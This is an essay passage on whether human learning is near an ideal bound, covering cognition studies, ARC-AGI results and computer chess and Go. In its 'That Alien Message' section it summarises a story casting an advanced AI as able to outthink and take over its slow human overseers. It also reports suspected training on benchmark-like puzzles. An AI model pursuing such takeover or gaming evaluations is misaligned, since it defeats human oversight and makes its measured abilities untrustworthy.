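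However, a median can be accurate even when the individual answers are not. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply with the same main title, simulated people who each remember only two examples. Asked how long a poem is if it has reached line seven, such a person might recall poems of five and twelve lines, discard the five as too short and answer twelve. If both examples are too short, the person adds 30% to the number in the question. The median answer of these simulated people fitted the students' answers better than the Bayesian optimum did in six of the eight subjects.

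The defence in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) used a different experiment, in which each answer a person gave determined the next question. Repeating this many times reveals what the person expects before seeing any evidence. The answers did not fit the two-example model and suggested that individuals have fairly sophisticated knowledge. Even so, these predictions are weak evidence for premise 3, because if a crowd of people who each remember only two examples can come so close to the optimum, a better mind could do only slightly better on the task.

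### Where people fall short

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight kinds of perceptual task and found departures from the optimum in nearly all of them. In one example from their own data, 17 people judged which way a striped pattern was tilted, in four sessions of 480 trials each. The two tilts were equally common, but in 57 of the 68 sessions the participant significantly favoured one answer. The biases went in different directions, so the group as a whole could look unbiased.

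Ernst and Banks's result also has many exceptions. In some experiments people trusted vision more than its reliability justified, and in others they did no better with two sources of information than with one. Children do not combine their senses optimally until they are about ten. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, found a larger loss when people had to choose among several possibilities instead of two. In all four of their experiments, people's decisions did not use most of the information their senses had registered.

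Rahnev and Denison think general claims of optimality and suboptimality about perception are both meaningless, because the verdict depends on what the researcher assumes. A volunteer who answers carelessly to save effort may be making a sensible trade-off, and almost any behaviour is mathematically optimal for someone with suitable prior beliefs. This objection weakens premise 3 more than the critics' case, since premise 3 is a general claim of near-optimality.

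Deliberate reasoning produces cruder errors. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a woman who had been active in causes such as opposition to nuclear weapons. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The effect appeared again in a replication with 1,032 people, although a similar problem about a man called James did not clearly produce it.

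Even more people fail the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets it right. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled hundreds of experiments and confirmed that people tend to overlook a card that could prove the rule false.

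People make both errors less often when the circumstances change. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin report that small payments for correct answers made the Linda error less common, and that it fell dramatically when people could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. Nautilus describes a version of Wason's puzzle with the same logic, in which people play police officers checking that beer drinkers are over 21, and 75% solved it. An ideal learner would solve the puzzle in either form. People often have the ability but fail to apply it, which suggests that training or working with others could remove some of the gap.

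### Why perception looks better than reasoning

Part of the difference between perception and reasoning comes from how researchers score them. Researchers who study perception usually allow for the limits of people's senses and judge only how well people use the information they receive. No one makes a similar allowance for a poor grasp of logic when scoring answers to Wason's puzzle. If both fields used the same standard, people would look worse at perception or better at reasoning.

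There may also be a real difference between people and an ideal learner. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* proposes that people allow for errors in what they see but not for the errors they add when they combine several pieces of information. In its experiments, people judged the average tilt of a set of striped patterns. When the patterns were faint, people sensibly relied more on their knowledge of which answers were common. When the patterns were clear but varied in tilt, people averaged them less reliably, yet were overconfident and neglected that knowledge.

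Practice and evolution probably matter too. People judge sizes and distances all day and soon find out when they are wrong, and their ancestors did the same for millions of years. Abstract logic is recent, and mistakes in it often go unnoticed. On this account, people are closest to the bound on old, frequent tasks with quick feedback, which are rare in science.

### A child's words and a machine's

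Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. English-speaking children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of twelve. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 300,000 times the 84 million.

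The ratio somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages and much about programming, medicine and law. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, allows a fairer comparison by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text. One of its tests checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did so about 86% of the time, slightly below the rate at which individual people agree with the answer key. But it scored under 60% on questions about how everyday objects and people behave, where guessing would give 50%. Its training also repeated the 100 million words many times.

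Children learn much more from a given number of words than current models do, though their advantage is smaller for grammar than for knowledge of the world. They get some of this extra knowledge through senses other than hearing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, about fifty times the text used to train a large language model. But vision cannot be the whole explanation, because blind children also learn to talk well.

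People could be far ahead of the model without being near the bound. A rough calculation gives some idea of the possible headroom. In 2019 the cognitive scientists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, most of it the meanings of words. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, or five per word, so the 84 million words the child hears carry about 420 million bits. By the counting argument that applies to the number game, an ideal learner might need as little as a thirtieth of those words. It would really need more, because most of the information in a sentence is about its subject matter rather than about English. Nobody knows how much more, so the child could be fairly close to the bound or well below it.

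### What evolution supplies

Children start with some built-in knowledge, which Chollet's formula counts against a learner just as it counts experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Those bits have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. The total is still hundreds of times more than the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for English, so size alone does not rule out a large inherited contribution. That contribution cannot include English words, since a baby adopted into a Japanese family learns Japanese, but it could include an interest in faces and voices, the expectation that the world contains solid objects, and learning rules that suit human speech.

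In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues published an experiment that shows how much prior knowledge can matter. They redrew a simple video game so that players could not recognize its ladders, keys and enemies, and changed other features that players take for granted. The rules stayed the same, but the time people needed to finish rose from about two minutes to over twenty. A good part of what looks like fast learning in the original game was knowledge the players already had. Some of it was inherited and some was learned in childhood, but the experiment cannot show how much came from each.

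How much of the human advantage this explains also depends on what counts as training. If evolution's hundreds of millions of years of trial and error count, people are very inefficient learners. If they don't count because a newborn has experienced none of them, it is hard to see why a machine's training should count when it meets a new task. A defender of premise 3 cannot count the machine's past training and ignore human evolution. Counting only the information each starts with, as Chollet does, is the fairest method, but nobody can yet measure that information well in either people or machines.

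### Five hundred variables and a notebook

Towell accepts that people learn from few examples about as well as anything could, but only on certain kinds of problems. People can consciously consider about seven things at once, though psychologists have since put the number nearer four. Towell argues that this limit forces people to simplify, which is how they form abstract ideas. But it also keeps them from seeing a pattern that is spread across 500 variables and absent from every group of seven, even if they take notes.

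We can test the claim with a simple pattern of this kind. Some of 500 switches control a lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of those switches are up. The observer doesn't know which switches matter. If more than seven do, the positions of any seven switches give no information about the lamp. Yet slightly more than 500 random observations are almost always enough to identify the switches that matter. A patient student could do this on paper by treating each observation as an equation and combining the equations two at a time. At one small addition a second, the work would take about a year.

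Towell is right about discovery more often than about calculation. A notebook can remove the limit when someone has a method, but it can't supply the idea that the lamp follows an odd-or-even rule. Someone who sees only seven switches has to guess that rule, while someone who could see them all at once might notice it.

Towell's main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of hundreds of units called amino acids, and its final shape depends on how they all affect one another. Towell says the problem cannot be broken into small pieces, and that AlphaFold succeeded by considering the whole network of interactions at once. But in 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research folded a dozen small proteins on a special-purpose supercomputer by adding up forces that each involve only a few atoms. AlphaFold also works in small pieces. The 2020 version keeps a table with an entry for every pair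 of amino acids and makes an enormous number of adjustments to these entries, each of which takes a third amino acid into account.

Biologists themselves had discovered one of AlphaFold's main clues, that two positions in a protein probably touch in the folded shape if they tend to change together across related species. People could therefore understand parts of the problem, but they could not carry out the work or find all the regularities that AlphaFold learned. The case supports a practical version of Towell's objection, but it does not support the view that machines learn from less evidence, since AlphaFold trained on about 170,000 known structures.

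Towell himself thinks hunches, like a mechanic's sense that an engine is about to fail, are complex patterns that the brain has detected but cannot put into words. If so, people do relate hundreds of variables at once, as they do when they recognise a face. The limit of seven applies to deliberate thought, and the objection is strongest where experience has given people no hunches, as with proteins.

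### "That Alien Message"

In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky argues that people are very far from an ideal learner. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to change brightness in a precise sequence that encodes a picture. More pictures follow, and the best minds on Earth have years to study each one before the next arrives. They work out that their universe is a simulation and infer the physics of the world outside it from very little data. The beings who run the simulation think so slowly that they have barely started the conversation when the people inside are ready to take over.

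Readers naturally side with the people, and Yudkowsky then points out that an advanced AI would be in the people's position and humanity in the slow beings' position. He adds that an ideal learner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

A single frame from an old webcam contains about 7 million bits before compression, and a few thousand might be enough to write down the basic equations of physics. By that count, the idea that an ideal learner could come up with general relativity by watching a webcam video of a falling apple is less absurd than it sounds. But most of those 7 million bits describe the lighting, the background and the faults of the camera. The video would also give the learner no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, because near the Earth's surface their predictions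 differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every computable theory from the beginning, so general relativity would be among its hypotheses before it saw any video.

Mercury's orbit provides a better test than the apple. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet that would explain the shift, until Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915. He probably needed the experiments on light and electricity done in those 56 years, though an ideal learner might have managed with fewer of them, and nobody has calculated how many. If he needed nothing learned after 1859, the delay shows only that people think slowly, which the conversion ratio doesn't measure.

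## Have machines learned new tasks more efficiently than people?

The most direct way to test premise 3 is to give people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks and count how much experience each needs. ARC Prize has come closest to doing this. Its ARC-AGI tests follow Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. During 2026, the best machine score on the newest test rose from about 0.5% to 100%.

### The grid puzzles

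ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, so a puzzle takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of its testers had solved, but the average tester scored 53% or lower, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

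Machines did poorly on these puzzles for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

These scores are weak evidence about the conversion ratio because developers can train models on millions of similar puzzles. As the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the working, so that the real test contains little that is new to the model. ARC Prize believes this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the standard ARC codes,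 although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC-AGI.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be harder to prepare for. It has 135 small games, and ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", so players have to find out what the keys do, what the shapes are and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules that the player has already learned.

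The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. This takes away much of the knowledge that made people quick at the ordinary video game in Dubey's experiment. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

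An action is a key press or a click that goes to the game. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes. The number of actions therefore roughly measures the experience a player needs, which is the *E* in Chollet's formula, and leaves out time and computing power.

### Who the people were

ARC Prize recruited members of the general public and tested them at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. There were 486 participants according to the paper, but 458 according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and a game went into the test only if at least two of them finished it.

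ARC Prize's slogan "Humans score 100%" means that at least one person could finish each game. The published results for the 25 public games list 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games are harder.

At launch, ARC Prize compared machines with the second-best human player on each level. On 14 April 2026 it switched to the median player, because on at least one level a lucky early choice could set a standard that good play could not match. The paper, dated six days later, still uses the second-best player in its scoring section but uses the upper median in its account of human performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the upper median as the current rule. If four or five people complete a level, the one with the third-fewest actions sets the baseline.

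Each level's baseline includes only the people who completed it. On the last level of the game that two of 14 people finished, the rule would pick the less efficient of those two. So the "median human" is an ordinary person on the easy levels but an unusually successful one on the hardest.

### The score

If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 115%

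With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 10 scores 100%. The formula would give 156% to an agent that takes 8, but scores are capped at 115%, so agents that take 8 or 3 actions both score 115%.

The score for each game is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number. An agent that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can therefore score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games and cannot exceed 100%, so the extra 15% an agent can earn on one level can only make up for a lower score on another.

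Low scores are easy to misread because of the squaring. An agent that completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 8%, and an agent that played efficiently but got stuck early in most games might score the same.

The cap on high scores matters more for the smoothness argument. *momom2's Shortform*, a forum critique of the test, complains that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman play. A machine that matches the baseline gets 100%, and so does one that needs a tenth as many actions. Scores could therefore climb steeply and then level off near 100%, as if machines were in the last stages of polishing a ball, even if they were still improving as fast as ever.

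### From half a per cent to 100%

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by a general-purpose model was 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's announcement gave 0.26%. The difference may be due to ARC Prize's April change to the scoring, which raised results slightly.

The table shows how scores rose after that. The figures come from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The last column is for a set-up that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

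| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table does not name the set-up behind Claude's 97.7%, but it can hardly be the standard one, where Claude scored 81.2%.

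The spring's models failed in ways people would recognise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 would settle on a wrong theory of a game and confidently keep playing by it. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas but could not choose between them. In one game it identified the key to the level, which was that shapes were mirrored, but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

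Unlike the earlier models, Astra turned its observations into a short list of rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The cap hides the size of this margin, but *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human median, with its reasoning preserved and its effort at maximum. These are launch-day figures. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics soon afterwards, so the exact margin may have changed.

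### Should a machine remember its own reasoning?

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the reasoning behind each move once it has made the move. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and condenses the older parts when they grow too long.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI responded in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that Sol would beat Opus 5 if it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argues that no test measures a model apart from the software around it, while ARC Prize replies that comparisons between companies are fair only if every model gets the same set-up. OpenAI's article adds that ARC Prize also prefers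 a simple set-up because it makes a model's shortcomings easier to see.

The adapter allows a fairer comparison between machines and people, though ARC Prize's reasoning makes sense for ranking companies. People playing a game remember why they made their last move, and they would do worse if they had to rely on notes, without being any less intelligent. The adapter also gives the model no information about the games. As Constantin notes, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. Without the adapter, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort. The standard set-up therefore seems to measure, in large part, how well a model copes with forgetting.

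Some early reports made progress look faster than it was by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months.

Other set-ups add human ideas about how to play, which makes them worse evidence. In the set-up built by Zeng and colleagues, a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. They report a score of about 99% on the public games. But their system used a different model to replay any game on which it scored below 80, and kept the better result. ARC Prize's human testers got one attempt. Such help also doesn't always carry over to other games. ARC Prize found that a set-up built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

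If only the standard set-up counts, machines still learn these games less efficiently than people, but the gap is small. An agent that completed every level with 11% more actions than the baseline would score 81.2%, the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

A system can come close without using a giant company's best model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 contest that runs a compressed, freely available model on one graphics card, without internet access. As it plays, the agent records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and it rereads these notes later. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about them came from playing and its own notes.

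### What the players already knew

A count of actions measures experience but leaves out priors, which Chollet's formula also counts against a learner. Suppose a person starts a game with priors *P* = 0.4 and needs experience *E* = 1.2, and that the generalization difficulty is 0.48. The person's ratio is 0.48 / 1.6 = 0.30. A machine with the same priors that needs half the experience scores higher, at 0.48 / 1.0 = 0.48. But if practice on thousands of similar games has raised the machine's priors to *P* = 0.8, less of the solution is new to it, so the generalization difficulty also falls, say to 0.16. The machine's ratio is then 0.16 / 1.4, or about 0.11, which is well below the person's even though the machine still needed only half the experience.

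Nobody can yet put real numbers into this calculation. Today's models were trained on a great deal of text about games, puzzles and programming. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called Astra's result impressive but not proof of AGI. He complained that outsiders know little about how the system works. That is a serious gap here, because training on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3 would explain much of Astra's speed. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems out of its official results, but it can't inspect a company's model.

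Faisal mentions an entry in the 2026 contest that gives some indication of what machines can do with less preparation. The model was trained from scratch and has 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. It scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, below the average tester's score, though on a different selection of puzzles.

The results show that a trained machine can need less experience of an unfamiliar game than a typical adult does. They don't establish that machines have a higher conversion ratio than people, because people also bring unmeasured priors to the games. As recently as April 2026, ARC Prize's paper described machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" as well out of reach. These games don't yet test the innovation part, which ARC Prize plans to test with ARC-AGI-4,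 due in early 2027.

### How few actions are possible?

Premise 3 concerns the distance between people and the best possible learner, so beating people matters mainly for what it reveals about that distance. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines three reference points for a game:

- the optimal playthrough, an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game completely
- the best first-run playthrough, which takes the fewest actions that any tested person needed on each level and adds them up
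- the human baseline

The paper gives no overall figure for the distances between them. The optimal playthrough would also be too strict a standard, because a newcomer has to use some actions to find out the rules. The right comparison is with an ideal learner who has never seen the game. That learner would need more actions than the optimal playthrough, and the number is much harder to calculate.

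Defending the scoring in an online discussion soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet himself wrote that even the best human action count was far from optimal. This seems to conflict with his remark the same spring that the ball is "already pretty damn spherical". He could answer that the remark was about smart people across the whole range of human tasks, while the testers were ordinary members of the public playing unfamiliar games for an afternoon. But then ARC-AGI-3, the test that comes closest to measuring intelligence as he defines it, can't be used as evidence that people are near the bound.

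If Astra can finish levels in about half as many actions as the median player, an ideal learner with Astra's starting knowledge would need no more actions than Astra. By this rough estimate, the median player is at most about half as efficient as that ideal learner. An ideal learner that started with only a person's knowledge might need more actions.

A machine that halves the total number of actions could also be more than twice as efficient at learning. Suppose a level takes 20 actions for someone who knows the rules, and the median person takes 50 while the machine takes 25. The person spent 30 actions learning the rules and the machine spent five, so the machine explored six times as efficiently. On a level that is nearly all routine moves, even an ideal learner would need almost as many actions as a person.

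None of this shows how far the best people are from the bound. ARC Prize's headline comparison is with the median person, and a gifted player might also use half as many actions. The testers also had little reason to use few actions. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by trying things quickly than by thinking hard before each move. Their successful attempts had a median length of about eight minutes. Astra had no limit on its thinking time and cost roughly $340 a game, compared with about $20 for a human tester.

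ARC Prize has published step-by-step records of all 342 human attempts at the public games, so researchers can compare models with the best tested player on each level. A fairer contest would give strong puzzle-solvers games that nobody has seen and pay them for using few actions. If they matched Astra, its lead over the median player would be no larger than ordinary differences between people. If they still needed twice as many actions, that would be strong evidence against premise 3 for this kind of task, unless Astra's training had already taught it most of what the games require.

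## How far is the best human play from perfect play?

Nobody can yet calculate how few actions an ideal learner would need in ARC Prize's games. Board games are easier to judge. Mathematicians have worked out what perfect play achieves in some of them, and in others, programs come much closer to it than people do. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but in larger games even the best players fall somewhat short of perfect play.

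### Checkers

Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*. In 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, set out to solve it. His team worked backwards from the end of the game, finding the result of perfect play from every position with only a few pieces left. They also worked forwards from the start until they reached positions they had already solved. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), they proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Chow (2007) notes in *Checkers is a draw* that the proof covers games from the usual starting position, not every position that could arise.

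Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor, probably came closer to perfect play than anyone has in a game of this size. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, he had lost only three tournament games between 1950 and 1992, when he played Schaeffer's program Chinook. He won that match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. The first six games of a 1994 rematch were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because he was ill.

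Tinsley lost about one game in twenty to Chinook in 1992. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so in each loss he must have made a mistake that Chinook could exploit. His tournament record is better still, but it overstates his accuracy. Opponents often played dull games against him in the hope of a draw, which gave him fewer chances to go wrong, and a mistake did not hurt his record if the opponent missed it. Generations of players could miss the same thing. Grayson (2007), in *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, shows a position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

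Tinsley did not think he had exhausted checkers. He compared chess to a limitless ocean and checkers to "looking into a bottomless well" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2008).

### Chess

Nobody has solved chess, which has at least 10<sup>40</sup> positions, so the best programs have to stand in for a perfect player. They still make mistakes, so their lead over the best human players is a minimum estimate of the gap between human and perfect play.

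Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player rated *R* who meets an opponent rated *R<sub>o</sub>* can expect to score, per game,

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>o</sub>* − *R*)/400</sup>)

Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April chess program ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is 848 points. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>2.12</sup>), or about 0.0075 points per game, equivalent to three draws and 197 losses in 200 games.

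An average serious player is rated about 1500, according to *Superhuman isn't well specified*. Carlsen is rated 1,300 points higher, and Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is about two thirds as large.

These figures are rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. Another list, in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), puts Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Handicap games give more direct evidence. In 2020 the program Komodo beat Nakamura after starting two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*.

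Draws compress the rating scale near the top. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If a perfect player beat a strong program twice in a hundred games and drew the rest, it would score 51%. The rating formula converts that to a lead of just seven points, however much more the perfect player understands. Real programs already draw most of their games with one another. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* gives results for 27,000 games that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played against other leading programs. Stockfish drew 62% of them and lost only 5%, yet its overall score of 64% gives it a lead of only about 100 points.

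If the ratings of the best programs level off, nobody will be able to tell from the ratings alone whether the programs are nearly perfect or are still improving but drawing too often for their ratings to reflect it. Draws don't obscure the gap between programs and people, because people lose nearly every game.

The history of computer chess also counts against a ceiling near the human level. Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes researcher Katja Grace's finding that programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. IBM's Deep Blue reached the level of the best players in 1997, with an estimated rating of about 2850. Programs have since gained roughly another 800 points, whereas progress should have flattened out soon after 1997 if the best people had been close to perfect.

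### Go

Handicap stones are a natural unit for measuring headroom in Go. The weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move, and the number that makes the game even shows the difference in strength. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old.

Before 2016, Go professionals usually said they would need a handicap of two to four stones against God, meaning a perfect player. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, four games to one without a handicap. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. In 2019 Lee played two games with a two-stone handicap against the Korean program HanDol and won one and lost one.

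These few games suggest that the best professionals needed a handicap of about two stones against programs, and the programs have improved since then. A perfect player could presumably give them a larger handicap. So the professionals who guessed two stones were probably too optimistic, and those who guessed four may be right.

They were more wrong about which moves were good. Teachers had long told students not to invade a corner early in the game, but programs routinely did, and professionals now do too. Lee said afterwards that he "wondered whether the Go moves I ha[d] known were the right ones". Ke Jie wrote that perhaps no human had even touched the edge of the truth of Go.

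Experts can judge how far they are behind a slightly stronger player because that player punishes their mistakes, but they have no such evidence about mistakes that everyone makes. Chollet lacks the same kind of evidence for his view that people are near the bound, since he has no more intelligent learner to compare them with.

The programs also have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats professionals. He used a tactic that another program had found, slowly surrounding a group of KataGo's stones in a way that it failed to recognise as dangerous. Because KataGo's play is imperfect, its usual lead over professionals is another minimum for the gap between the best human play and perfect play in Go.

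### Learning from the programs

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how the quality of professional Go changed over time. It used 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. If the human move gave a chance of winning three percentage points lower than KataGo's, it scored 97. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's.

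The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence that no earlier game contained. Novel moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points, and all other moves by about 0.6. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move adds up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who has not improved.

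Players had not just memorised the programs' moves. The improvement remained when Shin and colleagues left out every move that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have left all known sequences. KataGo's evaluations may favour players who have picked up its style. The timing alone cannot prove that programs caused the change, but no other explanation fits such a sudden rise as well.

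Professionals before 2016 had not reached the limit of human ability, let alone of the game, though someone looking at those 66 flat years could reasonably have concluded that they had. The improvement also gives some support to premise 4, that people can get most of the machines' advantages through tools, but the professionals still lose to the programs they learn from.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that might correspond to chess concepts. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games, then found positions that illustrated each one.

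Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's answers, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in all. Every grandmaster did better in the last stage than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Four players are too few to rule out luck or practice, and Schut and colleagues describe one case where the teaching failed. Still, it seems that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts that they had not found by themselves.

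### Search or understanding?

A defender of the smoothness argument can reply that programs win by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations, and that a grandmaster may understand each position just as well or better. Researchers can test this by removing the search, so that a neural network processes the position once and outputs a move.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes training such a network on positions from 10 million human games, with Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and because programs punish its occasional blunders more severely. They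 add that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

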